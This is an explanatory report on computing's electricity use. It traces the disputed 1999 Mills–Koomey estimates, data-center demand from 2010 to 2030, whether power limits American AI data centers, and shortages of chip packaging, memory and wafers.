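The forecast's largest error was Mills's assumption that each big computer drew 250 kilowatts day and night, half for the machine and half for cooling. The Berkeley laboratory's own new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world, drew 150 kilowatts. IBM rated its latest mainframe at no more than 6.4 kilowatts, and it probably drew about half that, 3.2 kilowatts, because a rating is the most a machine could draw. Koomey and his colleagues quadrupled the 3.2 kilowatts to allow for attached equipment and added half again for cooling, which gave 19.2 kilowatts.

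Mills used the number of web sites as the number of servers, the computers that store them. Koomey's team guessed that each server held five sites, but the result hardly depends on this guess. If every site had its own server, the corrected total would rise from 36 TWh to about 44 TWh, still less than a sixth of Mills's figure.

Koomey and colleagues objected even more strongly to estimating the internet's electricity use separately. A family might use its PC for letters, accounts, games and the web, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of the PC's electricity to attribute to the internet. Some internet use also replaced other uses of electricity, such as fax machines and television. They recommended counting all office and network equipment, whatever people did with it, because the total number of PCs is known far better than the number "associated with the Internet".

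### Mills's defense

Mills defended the estimate in emails and before Congress in February 2000. His best evidence was a 1995 federal survey that attributed 4% of the national electricity supply to computers in commercial buildings alone. His own model's figure of 6% for all computers that year seemed a reasonable match. He pointed out that Americans had since installed more than $1 trillion of new information technology.

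However, a rise in computers' share of US electricity from 6% in 1995 to 13% in 1998 does not fit the national totals. US consumption grew 2.1% a year, or about 6% over those three years. If Mills's two percentages cover the same equipment, computers' use would have grown by an amount equal to nearly 8% of total 1995 consumption, so all other use combined would have had to fall during an economic boom.

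Mills also argued that critics were wrong to focus on his figure of 1,000 watts for a PC, because the electricity it uses in a year matters more. He had assumed about 750 kilowatt-hours, and other published estimates ran from 450 to 2,000. Koomey replied that the highest estimates were for machines left on all day, every day. An office PC and monitor used about 400 kilowatt-hours, and Mills was supposed to be counting only the third of the working week that people spent online. That left about 140 kilowatt-hours, a fifth of his figure. Much of the disagreement over PCs was therefore about which use to count rather than about the measurements.

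Mills had a fair complaint about the laboratory's first reply. Koomey's team said his 8% was eight times too high but refused to let him quote them as saying the internet used 1%. Koomey thought the 1% figure would suggest more precision than such a shaky calculation could support. The team then did the full count it had recommended and finished in June 2000. All office, telephone and network equipment in the country used 86 TWh, and manufacturing that equipment used at most another 21 TWh. The total was about 3.2% of US electricity, a quarter of Mills's 13%.

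According to Koomey's *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*, a separate study for the US Department of Energy confirmed the Berkeley results in 2002. By then the claim had spread widely, and journalists had kept citing the 8% and 13% figures after the rebuttals. Huber and Mills repeated their case in the Wall Street Journal in September 2000, adding that a handheld Palm organizer used as much electricity as a refrigerator, counting the network behind it. Koomey and others, with help from Palm, published a refutation of the refrigerator comparison in 2004.

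The forecast's ten-year period ended in 2009. In 2020, data centers used about 2% of US electricity, according to Koomey (2026) in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*. Computing of every kind, including PCs and phones, used about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024.

One of Mills's arguments has held up better than the rest. In 1980 and 1981, respected energy researchers predicted that US electricity demand would hardly grow, because households already owned most of the appliances they wanted and the appliances were getting more efficient. Demand then grew by nearly 60% in two decades. Koomey dismissed this as irrelevant, and it didn't support the 8% figure. But it was a real example of new uses raising demand faster than efficiency gains reduced it, which happened with data centers about twenty years later.

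### The flat decade

Data centers' electricity use grew quickly in the 2000s and then almost stopped growing. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Eric Masanet, Koomey and others estimated that data centers worldwide used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, about 1% of the world's electricity. A compute instance in the table is a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer. Several can run on one server. The figures come from Koomey's *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020).

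| Worldwide, 2010 to 2018 | Change |
|---|---|
| Data stored | 26 times |
| Data traffic | 11 times |
| Compute instances | 6.5 times |
| Physical servers | 1.3 times |
| Servers needed per workload | down to a fifth |
| Electricity per terabyte stored | down to about a tenth |
| Ratio of a building's total electricity to its computing equipment's | down by 25% |
| **Total electricity** | **1.06 times** |

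Much of the saving came from running more on each server. A server draws a lot of power even when idle, and in 2010 many companies ran only one program on each. By 2018 a typical server ran five times as many instances, so 6.5 times as many instances needed only 1.3 times as many servers. Operators also used less electricity for cooling and other overheads. Multiplying the growth in servers by the effect of lower overheads gives 1.3 × 0.75, or about 0.98, close to the measured 1.06. This is only a rough check, because it ignores storage, networks and changes in each server's power use.

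Some earlier analysts had extrapolated data centers' electricity use from traffic or other measures of demand. They concluded that it had doubled over the past decade and would triple or quadruple in the next. Masanet's team instead counted the equipment and multiplied by the electricity each type used, as Koomey had in 1999. No government compiled official figures, as Aspen Global Change Institute's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) notes, so estimates depended on the method.

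Some of these savings could not go on for long, because a building's total electricity use cannot fall below that of its computers, and a busy server has no idle time left to fill. Masanet's team calculated that the remaining savings could absorb one more doubling of computing demand after 2018. Compute instances had been doubling about every three years, so the flat period could be expected to last until about 2021. In Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020), Masanet warned of a "possible sharp rise in energy use later this decade".

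The paper's flat trend got more attention than its warning. Hölzle, who ran technical infrastructure at Google, wrote in *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever* (2020) that the paper "validated" the efforts of Google and other industry leaders. Some analysts expected data centers worldwide to use only about 210 TWh in 2023. US utilities also expected slow growth, and their combined forecasts in 2022 had the country's summer peak rising by only 24 gigawatts in five years, according to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025).

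### Growth after 2018

Data centers used 485 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 17% more than in 2024, while world electricity demand grew by 3%. If the agency and Masanet's team counted the same kinds of buildings, data centers' electricity use doubled between 2018 and 2024.

In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centers would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. In November it put the figure at roughly 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). On the April path, data centers would use about 730 TWh in 2028, or 3.5 times the 2018 figure, so the tripling or quadrupling that Masanet's team criticized may well happen. The team was still right to reject the reasoning, because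 the earlier analysts overstated how much electricity data centers used at the time and ignored the falling energy use per task. Demand grew faster than those savings only once AI was used on a large scale.

According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, power use per AI task is falling faster than efficiency has ever improved in the history of energy. Total use still rose because more people used AI and adopted more energy-intensive applications such as agents. In the 2010s, falling energy per task had been enough to keep total use flat, so forecasters cannot predict total use from efficiency alone.

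The number of machines also started rising much faster. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that the US had 16.3 million servers in 2018 and 30.9 million in 2024, of which 4.2 million contained AI accelerators. American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. The report, from the same Berkeley laboratory, also multiplies a count of equipment by measured power. Its central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

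The forecast is very sensitive to how heavily AI servers are used. Smith and colleagues assume that servers answering users' requests will run at 20% of capacity on average in 2030 and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. If both figures were 30%, the total would be 782 TWh, a difference of 133 TWh, which is more than two-thirds of what all American data centers used in 2024. The number of chips is also uncertain. Since the laboratory's 2024 report, market analysts have cut their estimates of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half while raising their revenue estimates, because each new chip is larger and more expensive.

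Smith and colleagues' central figure is probably somewhat high, since it would give the US about 65% of the IEA's 1,000 TWh, up from about 46% in 2024. One reason it may be too high is that the team had no data on where companies install custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, so it counted every one shipped worldwide as installed in the US. The team's scenario with 15% fewer AI chips, partly to allow for this, gives 578 TWh. Even the low end of the team's range is 2.7 times the 2024 figure.

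### The dispute over utility forecasts

Utilities' forecasts have climbed even faster than data centers' actual use. Their combined five-year forecast of growth in summer peak demand rose from 24 gigawatts in 2022 to 38 in 2023, 64 in 2024 and 166 in 2025. Data centers account for about 90 of the 166 gigawatts. The 2025 forecast implies that US electricity use will grow 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2030, according to slides from NASEO, the association of state energy officials, compared with 0.2% a year in the 2010s. By coincidence, Huber and Mills's forecast would have required the same 5.7% rate. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts close to 2%.

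Levy (2025) reported that some utilities say they will need two or three times as much electricity within a few years, and that regulators have begun to ask whether they can trust such figures. Koomey is again skeptical. In March 2026, he and his colleagues published a guide with the energy group GridLab, urging regulators to examine the assumptions behind forecasts of explosive growth. They warn that developers may file inflated or duplicate requests for grid connections, and that analysts have for decades overestimated the energy use of information technology.

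Koomey also argues that the growth is local. Koomey (2026), *MIT processor database just released*, describes a talk in which he showed that, of four large utility areas in Ohio, only AEP Ohio has seen significant growth in recent years. An extract in REGlobal from his 2025 guide for the Bipartisan Policy Center finds no evidence of explosive growth in national demand. Nvidia paid for that guide, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) acknowledges, and AMD, Amazon and Microsoft fund some of Koomey's other work. In 1999, by contrast, a coal group was paying for the high estimate. Koomey has published his assumptions, though, so readers can check them.

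National totals were strong evidence against Mills because his claim was about the present. If computers had already been using 13% of the country's electricity, the growth would have shown up in sales. The current dispute is mostly about 2030, and past sales cannot settle it. One sector can also grow fast while national use grows slowly. Data centers went from about 2% of US electricity in 2020 to 4.7% in 2024, while total use grew by less than 1% a year, so they probably account for most of the increase.

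Other estimates of demand only partly support the skeptics. Grid Strategies, a consulting firm, compared the utilities' 90 gigawatts with a projection from chip shipments and a count of projects scheduled by 2029, which gave 60 to 65 gigawatts. The firm concluded that utilities may be overstating data-center demand by as much as 40%, Canary Media reported. The Berkeley forecast implies a similar number of gigawatts, because growth from 192 to 649 TWh adds about 52 gigawatts of average draw, and peaks run higher. The utilities' forecast is therefore probably too high, but by a factor of about 1.5 at most, compared with a factor of eight for Mills's.

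The utilities' most likely mistakes resemble two of Mills's. He counted several web sites on one server as several servers, and a utility that adds up connection requests can count one data center several times if its developer has applied in several places. He also treated a machine's rated power as its actual use. A utility can make the same mistake with requested capacity, because developers ask for more than they will draw to allow for backup and maintenance. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half of their connection capacity on average, so 649 TWh in 2030 means an average draw of 74 gigawatts but 148 gigawatts of connections. A planner who treated the 148 gigawatts as steady demand would build for twice the electricity that data centers are expected to use.

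Utilities have overbuilt before. They expected the fast growth in electricity demand of the 1950s and 1960s to continue through the 1970s. Americans for Responsible Innovation attributes this mistake to "assumption drag", the failure to update a forecast as new information arrives. According to the NASEO figures, growth fell from 7.4% a year in the 1960s to 4.2% in the 1970s and 3.0% in the 1980s.

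The skeptics are more likely to repeat the mistake of planners in the early 2020s, who took a decade of flat demand as a guide to the next one. Koomey's list of past exaggerations is accurate, but it is weak evidence about a period when the number of AI servers is rising by millions. The careful method that cut Mills's estimate to an eighth now produces a forecast of more than three times current use. Regulators who discounted every high figure because of the 1999 forecast would have to reject the laboratory's forecast too.

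Overestimating electricity demand leads to overinvestment that ratepayers have to cover, and underestimating it raises the risk of blackouts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). The World Resources Institute warns that homes and businesses could end up paying for unneeded power plants and lines, and that new gas plants and delayed coal retirements could lock in emissions for decades even if the demand never materializes.

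Lovins has made the same case against overbuilding since 2025. He wants regulators to make developers use bonds or insurance to guarantee their payments for power, so that a market would price the risk of a project failing. RMI, the institute he co-founded, reports that grid planners have begun using stricter contract terms for large customers and checking old forecasts against what happened. Such terms discourage duplicate requests and protect other customers if a data center never opens. They help much less when a utility has forecast too little demand, because the region still has to wait years for new plants and lines.

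## Electric power for AI data centers, 2024 to 2026

In 2025 many analysts and AI companies said that a shortage of electricity was holding back American AI. Others replied that electricity makes up so little of AI's cost that companies would pay more to get it. Both sides had good evidence. Slow grid connections have delayed some American data centers for years, but developers have found more expensive ways to get power, and total capacity has kept growing fast.

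### What "power" can mean

A shortage of power for AI may mean a shortage of yearly energy, generating capacity, grid connections, equipment or permission to build. The US has enough yearly energy. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) found that AI is not exhausting the national supply, but that problems occur in particular regions when data centers are added faster than power plants and power lines.

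Generating capacity is harder to count, because planners care mainly about what a plant can deliver when the grid is most strained. A plant's nameplate capacity is its maximum output, and its accredited capacity is the part planners rely on at those hours. According to CSIS, PJM, the largest US grid operator, which covers much of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic, accredits nuclear at 95% of nameplate capacity, coal at 84%, gas at 78%, onshore wind at 34% and solar at 13%. Replacing one gigawatt of coal therefore takes about 6.5 gigawatts of solar. US nameplate capacity has grown by 172 gigawatts since 2010, to 1,318, but CSIS roughly estimates that accredited capacity stayed flat and may have fallen.

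To get a grid connection, a developer applies to the utility or grid operator, which studies whether the existing lines can carry the extra load. Power plants and large customers wait in separate queues. The 55-month median wait mentioned earlier is for plants, while the seven-year wait in Northern Virginia is for data centers. In PJM, connection times rose from under two years in 2008 to more than eight in 2025, according to *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026).

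Even projects that get through the queue may not be built. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) counts about 57 gigawatts of PJM projects that have finished their studies. But since 2020 developers have dropped about 24 gigawatts of projects that had signed connection agreements, largely because of permit denials, late equipment and failed financing.

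Gas turbines and the transformers that connect a plant to the grid used to take about 18 months to arrive and now take three to four years. *The Great Power Up*, a guide from the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives slightly shorter times, and one to three years for smaller gas engines.

Permission to build covers air-pollution permits, zoning and the consent of people living nearby. Permits caused 29% of the changes to PJM project schedules between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply delays caused 23%.

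| What may be short | Where | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly energy | Not short in the US as a whole | |
| Generating capacity at peak hours | PJM now, more US regions by 2027 | 4 to 6 years for a large, efficient gas plant |
| Grid connection | Northern Virginia and other crowded areas | Up to 7 years |
| Equipment | Worldwide | Large turbines 2 to 4 years, transformers 1 to 4, engines 1 to 3 |
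| Permits and local consent | Varies by state and county | No typical figure |

Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports the IEA's estimate that a high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long to build as a data center. A developer who starts both at once will therefore finish the building before the line or substation can supply it with electricity.

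### The case that power binds

CSIS's best evidence for calling electricity the binding constraint was that the largest cloud companies could not get enough of it for chips they already owned. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described chips sitting in inventory because the company lacked powered buildings to plug them into. Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs had called the grid's slow development "a critical bottleneck".

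Demand forecasts suggested the shortage would grow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Morgan Stanley forecast that the US would be 47 gigawatts short that year, even after counting planned on-site turbines and restarted nuclear reactors.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated the power shortage using a model of 40,000 American generating units. They expect developers to add 21 gigawatts of data centers in 2026, rising to 84 gigawatts a year by 2030. The grid gains only about 15 gigawatts of accredited capacity a year, perhaps rising to 20 by the end of the decade, and factories and homes need some of that too. They project that the grid will have no spare capacity by 2027 once reserves are set aside. Gas plants cannot close the gap soon, because fewer than 10 gigawatts a year will open in 2026 and 2027.

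PJM has already run short of capacity in its auctions, where power plants promise to be available in a future year. In the auction for 2027 to 2028, plants offered about 134.5 gigawatts of accredited capacity, 6.5 gigawatts less than PJM needed. That leaves a reserve of 14.4% above expected peak demand, against a target of 20%. The smaller reserve gives PJM less protection against a heat wave or a run of plant failures, though it does not make blackouts inevitable.

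### What electricity adds to the cost of a chip

In a December 2025 reply, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Dylan Patel, a co-author of the SemiAnalysis article, made a similar case in his March 2026 interview. He accepts that the grid cannot keep up but expects buyers to bypass it because they can afford to.

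Patel estimates that owning and running an H100 for five years costs about $1.40 an hour. Doubling the price of electricity would raise that to about $1.50, so electricity accounts for about ten cents, or 7%, of the total.

An H100 draws 700 watts, and GPUs use about 40% of a site's power, so each chip accounts for about 1.75 kilowatts. An electricity cost of ten cents an hour per chip therefore implies a price of 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is low but plausible for a very large American customer. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, doubling the price would add 14 cents, or 10%, to the hourly cost of each chip.

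Buyers can therefore choose expensive generators. Patel compares a combined-cycle gas plant, which uses waste heat from one turbine to drive a second, at $1,500 per kilowatt with alternatives costing up to $3,500. The extra $2,000 per kilowatt comes to $3,500 per H100, or 8 cents an hour before interest over the chip's five years, and most generators last much longer. For a gigawatt, the extra cost is $2 billion. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* put the building and chips for a site that size at about $30 billion.

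Waiting for electricity costs chip owners far more than paying extra for it. Patel has seen AI companies rent H100s for as much as $2.40 an hour on contracts of two to three years. At that price, an owner who has to wait a year for electricity loses about $20,000 per chip, while paying double for electricity costs about $900 per chip a year.

The calculation shows that buyers would pay a high price, but paying more cannot shorten every lead time. If a turbine factory has sold its output through 2029, a company that offers ten times the usual price still has to wait unless another buyer gives up a place in line. Patel's conclusion therefore depends on whether suppliers of other equipment can deliver sooner.

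### Generating power on site

Only three companies make the largest gas turbines, and together they could produce about 60 gigawatts a year for all customers. Patel counts 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment. Some adapt aircraft engines, and others sell piston engines like those in trucks and ships. Nebius, a cloud company, is running ship engines for a Microsoft data center in New Jersey. Bloom Energy sells fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it.

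| Source of power | Size claimed by Patel | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 60 gigawatts a year, for all buyers | Orders already fill the factories for years |
| Aircraft-type turbines, engines, fuel cells | Tens of gigawatts from each by 2030 | Air permits, fuel supply, higher cost |
| Solar with batteries | Tens of gigawatts by 2030 | Must cover nights and cloudy weeks |
| The grid's off-peak slack | About 200 gigawatts | Rules on cutting supply to customers at peak hours |

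Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect on-site generation to supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028, and annual sales of the equipment to pass 50 gigawatts by 2029. The IEA is much more cautious, estimating that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas could be supplying data centers worldwide, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. SemiAnalysis counts orders and plans that developers may not carry out, so its forecast is probably too high, though it won't be clear by how much until the generators arrive.

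Developers who leave the grid also lose its reliability. Data centers traditionally aimed to run 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A private power plant would need many spare generators to match that. AI companies have relaxed the standard. Many of the data centers Meta has built for AI have no backup generators and aim for 99%, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year. A training run can resume from a saved copy after an outage. Users notice when a chatbot is interrupted, but the company can send their requests to another site.

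Air-pollution permits are a bigger obstacle. xAI struggled with them in Memphis and built a power plant across the state line. Patel says the rules are easier in Texas, where several developers plan sites of five gigawatts or more with their own generation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that some of those plans show no sign of credible development.

Labor may be harder to replace than turbines. About 5,000 people worked on a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 400,000 people, and the US has roughly 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint" and expects builders to ease it by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers with their cooling and wiring, leaving less to connect on site.

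### Using the grid's spare hours

Utilities build the grid for the hottest afternoons, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. Patel argues that batteries and rarely used plants could cover those few peak hours and free 20% of a grid of about one terawatt, or 200 gigawatts. CSIS says the United States has effectively no spare capacity. The two claims are compatible because CSIS is describing capacity at the peak, while Patel is describing capacity during other hours.

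Patel's arithmetic holds for average use. Data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, 4.7% of the national total, so the whole country drew about 466 gigawatts on average. Another 200 gigawatts would raise the average to 666, still below the record peak of about 760 in July 2025. But adding 200 gigawatts at that peak would raise demand to about 960, more than existing plants could reliably supply. The plan works only if data centers stop drawing from the grid during peaks or someone builds enough backup. Power lines into a particular area may also be full when the national grid has spare capacity.

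A data center could cut its power use by pausing training, moving work elsewhere or running on batteries. The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional notes that AI services might be slower on very hot days and considers that a minor drawback. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexible demand could free tens of gigawatts, but they expect contracts and regulation to slow its adoption. PJM, for instance, wants to schedule such cuts in its normal market, because it has less use for cuts that operators can order only by hand in an emergency.

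Texas has gone furthest in writing rules for large sites. In June 2026, ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, approved a framework that limits how much power each site may draw. A 1,000-megawatt data center with its own new generators can connect if it never takes more than 100 megawatts from the grid. Some customers can connect without generators if they let ERCOT reduce their supply when lines are overloaded, for example from 150 megawatts to 100. ERCOT relaxes the limits as utilities build new lines.

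Some developers instead put data centers beside existing plants. Amazon plans to take 1,200 megawatts at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas by 2032. Building beside a plant can save the developer years, but it adds no generation, so the grid loses the power that the data center takes. State regulators can therefore require such a data center to cut its use in an emergency.

In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told PJM to write clear rules for data centers at power plants, and in June 2026 it approved a faster study, of about ten months, for new plants. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, flexible connection rules and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts of projects stuck in queues worldwide. Many of these projects are speculative, so the useful gain would be smaller.

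### Prices, idle chips and growth up to late 2026

Prices and queues show that grid capacity is scarce. PJM's capacity auction reached its price cap and still didn't secure enough supply, so the price understates how much buyers would have paid. Orders for gas turbines to power data centers rose 70% in 2025. A utility that agrees to supply 500 megawatts in 2027 may later delay delivery until 2029, often without paying a penalty.

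Turbines have become easier to find, however. By June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had reported a surge in turbines for resale and warned that orders might be at a temporary peak. They wrote that developers had got around the large manufacturers' limited capacity far more easily than many had feared. CSIS had expected the equipment shortage to delay new orders until 2030 or beyond, but it began to ease within about a year.

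Idle chips are the best evidence that a lack of power held back some companies in 2025. By March 2026 the evidence pointed more toward a shortage of chips. Patel said that cloud companies had already sold almost all the capacity due to open that quarter, and that AI companies were paying more for H100s that were two or three years old. If electricity were the scarcest input, owners would want to replace H100s with newer chips that do more work per watt, and the old ones would lose value. Their rising price suggests that new chips were scarce too. This evidence is not conclusive, because newer chips often need liquid cooling and stronger floors, which old buildings may lack. Patel blamed both limited chip production and slow installation.

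Growth in AI data centers did not slow. Epoch AI estimates that they had about 30 gigawatts of capacity worldwide at the end of 2025. The power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing 2.3-fold a year. Its computing capacity has doubled every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's series, which rises from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 to 300,000 by June 2025. Computing per watt therefore improved by about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI measures for AI hardware, so companies got their extra computing mainly by finding more power.

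That growth rules out a fixed ceiling on power, but computing might still have grown faster with more of it. The clearest case of easing a power shortage is xAI's Memphis site, where on-site turbines powered chips that the grid could not yet supply. Nationally, the test is how soon capacity reaches Anthropic's 50 gigawatts. Patel says over 70% of AI data centers are in the US, which would put US AI capacity at about 21 gigawatts at the end of 2025. He expects the country to add roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026. If most of that is for AI, US AI capacity would pass 50 gigawatts during 2027, a year before Anthropic's date.

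Announced projects are a poor guide to that pace. Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI and its partners, was planned to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but in April 2026 only 0.3 gigawatts were running, in Abilene. Six other American sites were under construction. Because their forecast is based on a count of individual buildings, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think headlines about delays are often overblown. But Patel reported that delays were causing several cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, to open less capacity than they had promised.

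In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA expects slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory to hold back growth together. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) presents this outlook as evidence that the real bottleneck is "power grids" and not AI chips, although chip packaging and memory are part of chip supply.

The dispute over these limits explains a large gap between forecasts. According to O'Sullivan's summary, the IEA expects 120 gigawatts of new data centers worldwide by the end of the decade. If American additions rise steadily from 21 to 84 gigawatts a year, as SemiAnalysis expects, they alone would total about 235 gigawatts from 2026 to 2030. The IEA says bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term forecasts less likely, but investment in removing those bottlenecks could push demand higher after 2030.

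### Where power binds

Northern Virginia has the clearest power shortage. Developers keep building there because its fiber networks give them fast connections to customers, and CSIS expects the region to have 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2030 despite the wait for power. AI training can happen far from users, so companies can move it to states with spare power or easier permits. Louisiana and Mississippi, which CSIS counted as having no data centers, have attracted projects of several gigawatts. The IEA found that in some fast-growing markets, planned data centers would draw more power than the whole local system does at its peak.

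Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, a business scholar at University College Dublin, made the same point in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, attributing the shortage to large data centers opening quickly in particular places. In those places, the supply of power determines which projects go ahead and when. For the US as a whole, the shortage has so far raised costs and changed where data centers are built more than it has limited the number of chips in use. That could change if buyers cannot get enough on-site generators before new gas plants open in 2028.

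Power does not limit AI data centers in China. The country has about 3,400 gigawatts of generating capacity, two and a half times as much as the US, and added 370 gigawatts in 2024, mostly solar and wind. David Fishman, who has followed Chinese energy for years, told Fortune that electricity "isn't even a question" in China. Data centers will account for 6% of the growth in Chinese electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, compared with 38% in the US, according to projections in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*.

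Local consent may become the hardest limit for American data center developers to buy their way around, because even a company that pays for a more expensive generator needs a county that will let it run. Fortune reported that data centers added at least $15 a month to a typical Ohio household's electricity bill in the summer of 2025. On-site gas plants also bring noise and exhaust. Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers*, expects the November 2026 elections to push developers out of some states and into worse locations, where they will wait longer for electricity.

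## Packaging, memory chips and wafers in AI chip supply

AI companies have been short of processors, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging since 2023. Packaging ran short first, and its capacity has since grown about ninefold. The supply of memory and wafers will probably take longer to catch up, because a chip factory takes years to build, while packaging tools arrive within months.

### From wafer to server

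TSMC makes the processor in Nvidia's Rubin accelerator on a 3-nanometer process. The name refers to a generation of manufacturing and no longer measures anything on the chip. The factory coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines light on it through a stencil and then adds or removes material to match the pattern. Patel says a 3-nanometer wafer goes through about 70 of these rounds. About 20 of them need an EUV tool, and those rounds make up nearly 30% of the wafer's cost.

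The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI chips comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. An HBM stack typically has eight or twelve DRAM chips, with vertical wires running through them and a controller chip at the bottom. TSMC then sets the processor and the stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon, which carries the short, dense wiring between them. Assemblers, many of them Taiwanese, build the finished packages into servers and racks.

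| Step | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | 2 to 3 years for a factory, 5 to 7 for a new process |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 2 years for a factory |
| Packaging | TSMC, with some work going to ASE, Amkor and Intel | At least 7 to 9 months for tools |
| Servers | Assemblers such as Pegatron | Less than a year for the data center that houses them |

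The factory and data center times come from Patel. The figure for a new process comes from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and the figure for packaging tools comes from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometer logic and 170,000 of DRAM. Memory therefore needs about three times as many wafers as logic.

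### Packaging from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* named packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the limits on AI chip output. TSMC had built its CoWoS packaging line as a small business for specialized chips and had to expand it very quickly.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
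| 2026 | 130,000 (estimate) |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 (reported) |
| 2028 | 260,000 (planned) |

The first three rows are rough because they come from a software company's blog, SoftwareSeni's *TSMC CoWoS Packaging the Silent Bottleneck in the AI Chip Supply Chain*. The 2026 and 2028 figures come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese news report. Chen attributes the 2027 figure to market talk.

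Epoch AI dates the worst of the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon were taking nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. The same four companies used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers. AI companies could outbid phone-chip makers for more wafers, but almost nobody outside AI was using CoWoS, so AI companies had to wait for new packaging lines.

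By the end of 2025 the four companies' share of CoWoS had fallen to between 80 and 85%. HBM had become scarcer than CoWoS, and many analysts worried more about electricity than about either. Packaging caught up fairly quickly because it is simpler than making chips and cheaper to expand. TSMC plans to spend 10 to 20% of its 2026 budget of $60 to $64 billion on packaging, testing, masks and other items, and 70 to 80% on advanced chipmaking.

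Customers could also use other packaging suppliers. Nvidia used Amkor, an American packaging company, for some chips bound for China. Google and Amazon have begun to use Intel's rival method, EMIB, for some of their own chips. Moving a 3-nanometer design to another manufacturer was harder, because the chip had to be redesigned for each manufacturer's process.

### The wafer shortage of 2026

Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argued in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article from March, that wafers and memory had become the main limit. Phones and PCs had until then used most of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometer process. In 2026 Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their main accelerators to that process, along with the processors and network chips that work beside them. They estimated that AI would take just under 60% of the 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

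TSMC could not simply order more chipmaking tools, because they have to stand in a cleanroom, a space with almost no dust in the air, and its cleanrooms were full. Chiam and colleagues expected supply to fall short of demand for two years.

The shortage began with investment decisions TSMC made years earlier. The AI building boom started in late 2022, but TSMC's yearly investment didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. It spent $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC's customers discuss their plans with it at least two to three years ahead, but it still underestimated their demand. In January 2026 it expected revenue to grow by close to 30% that year, and by October it expected about 44%.

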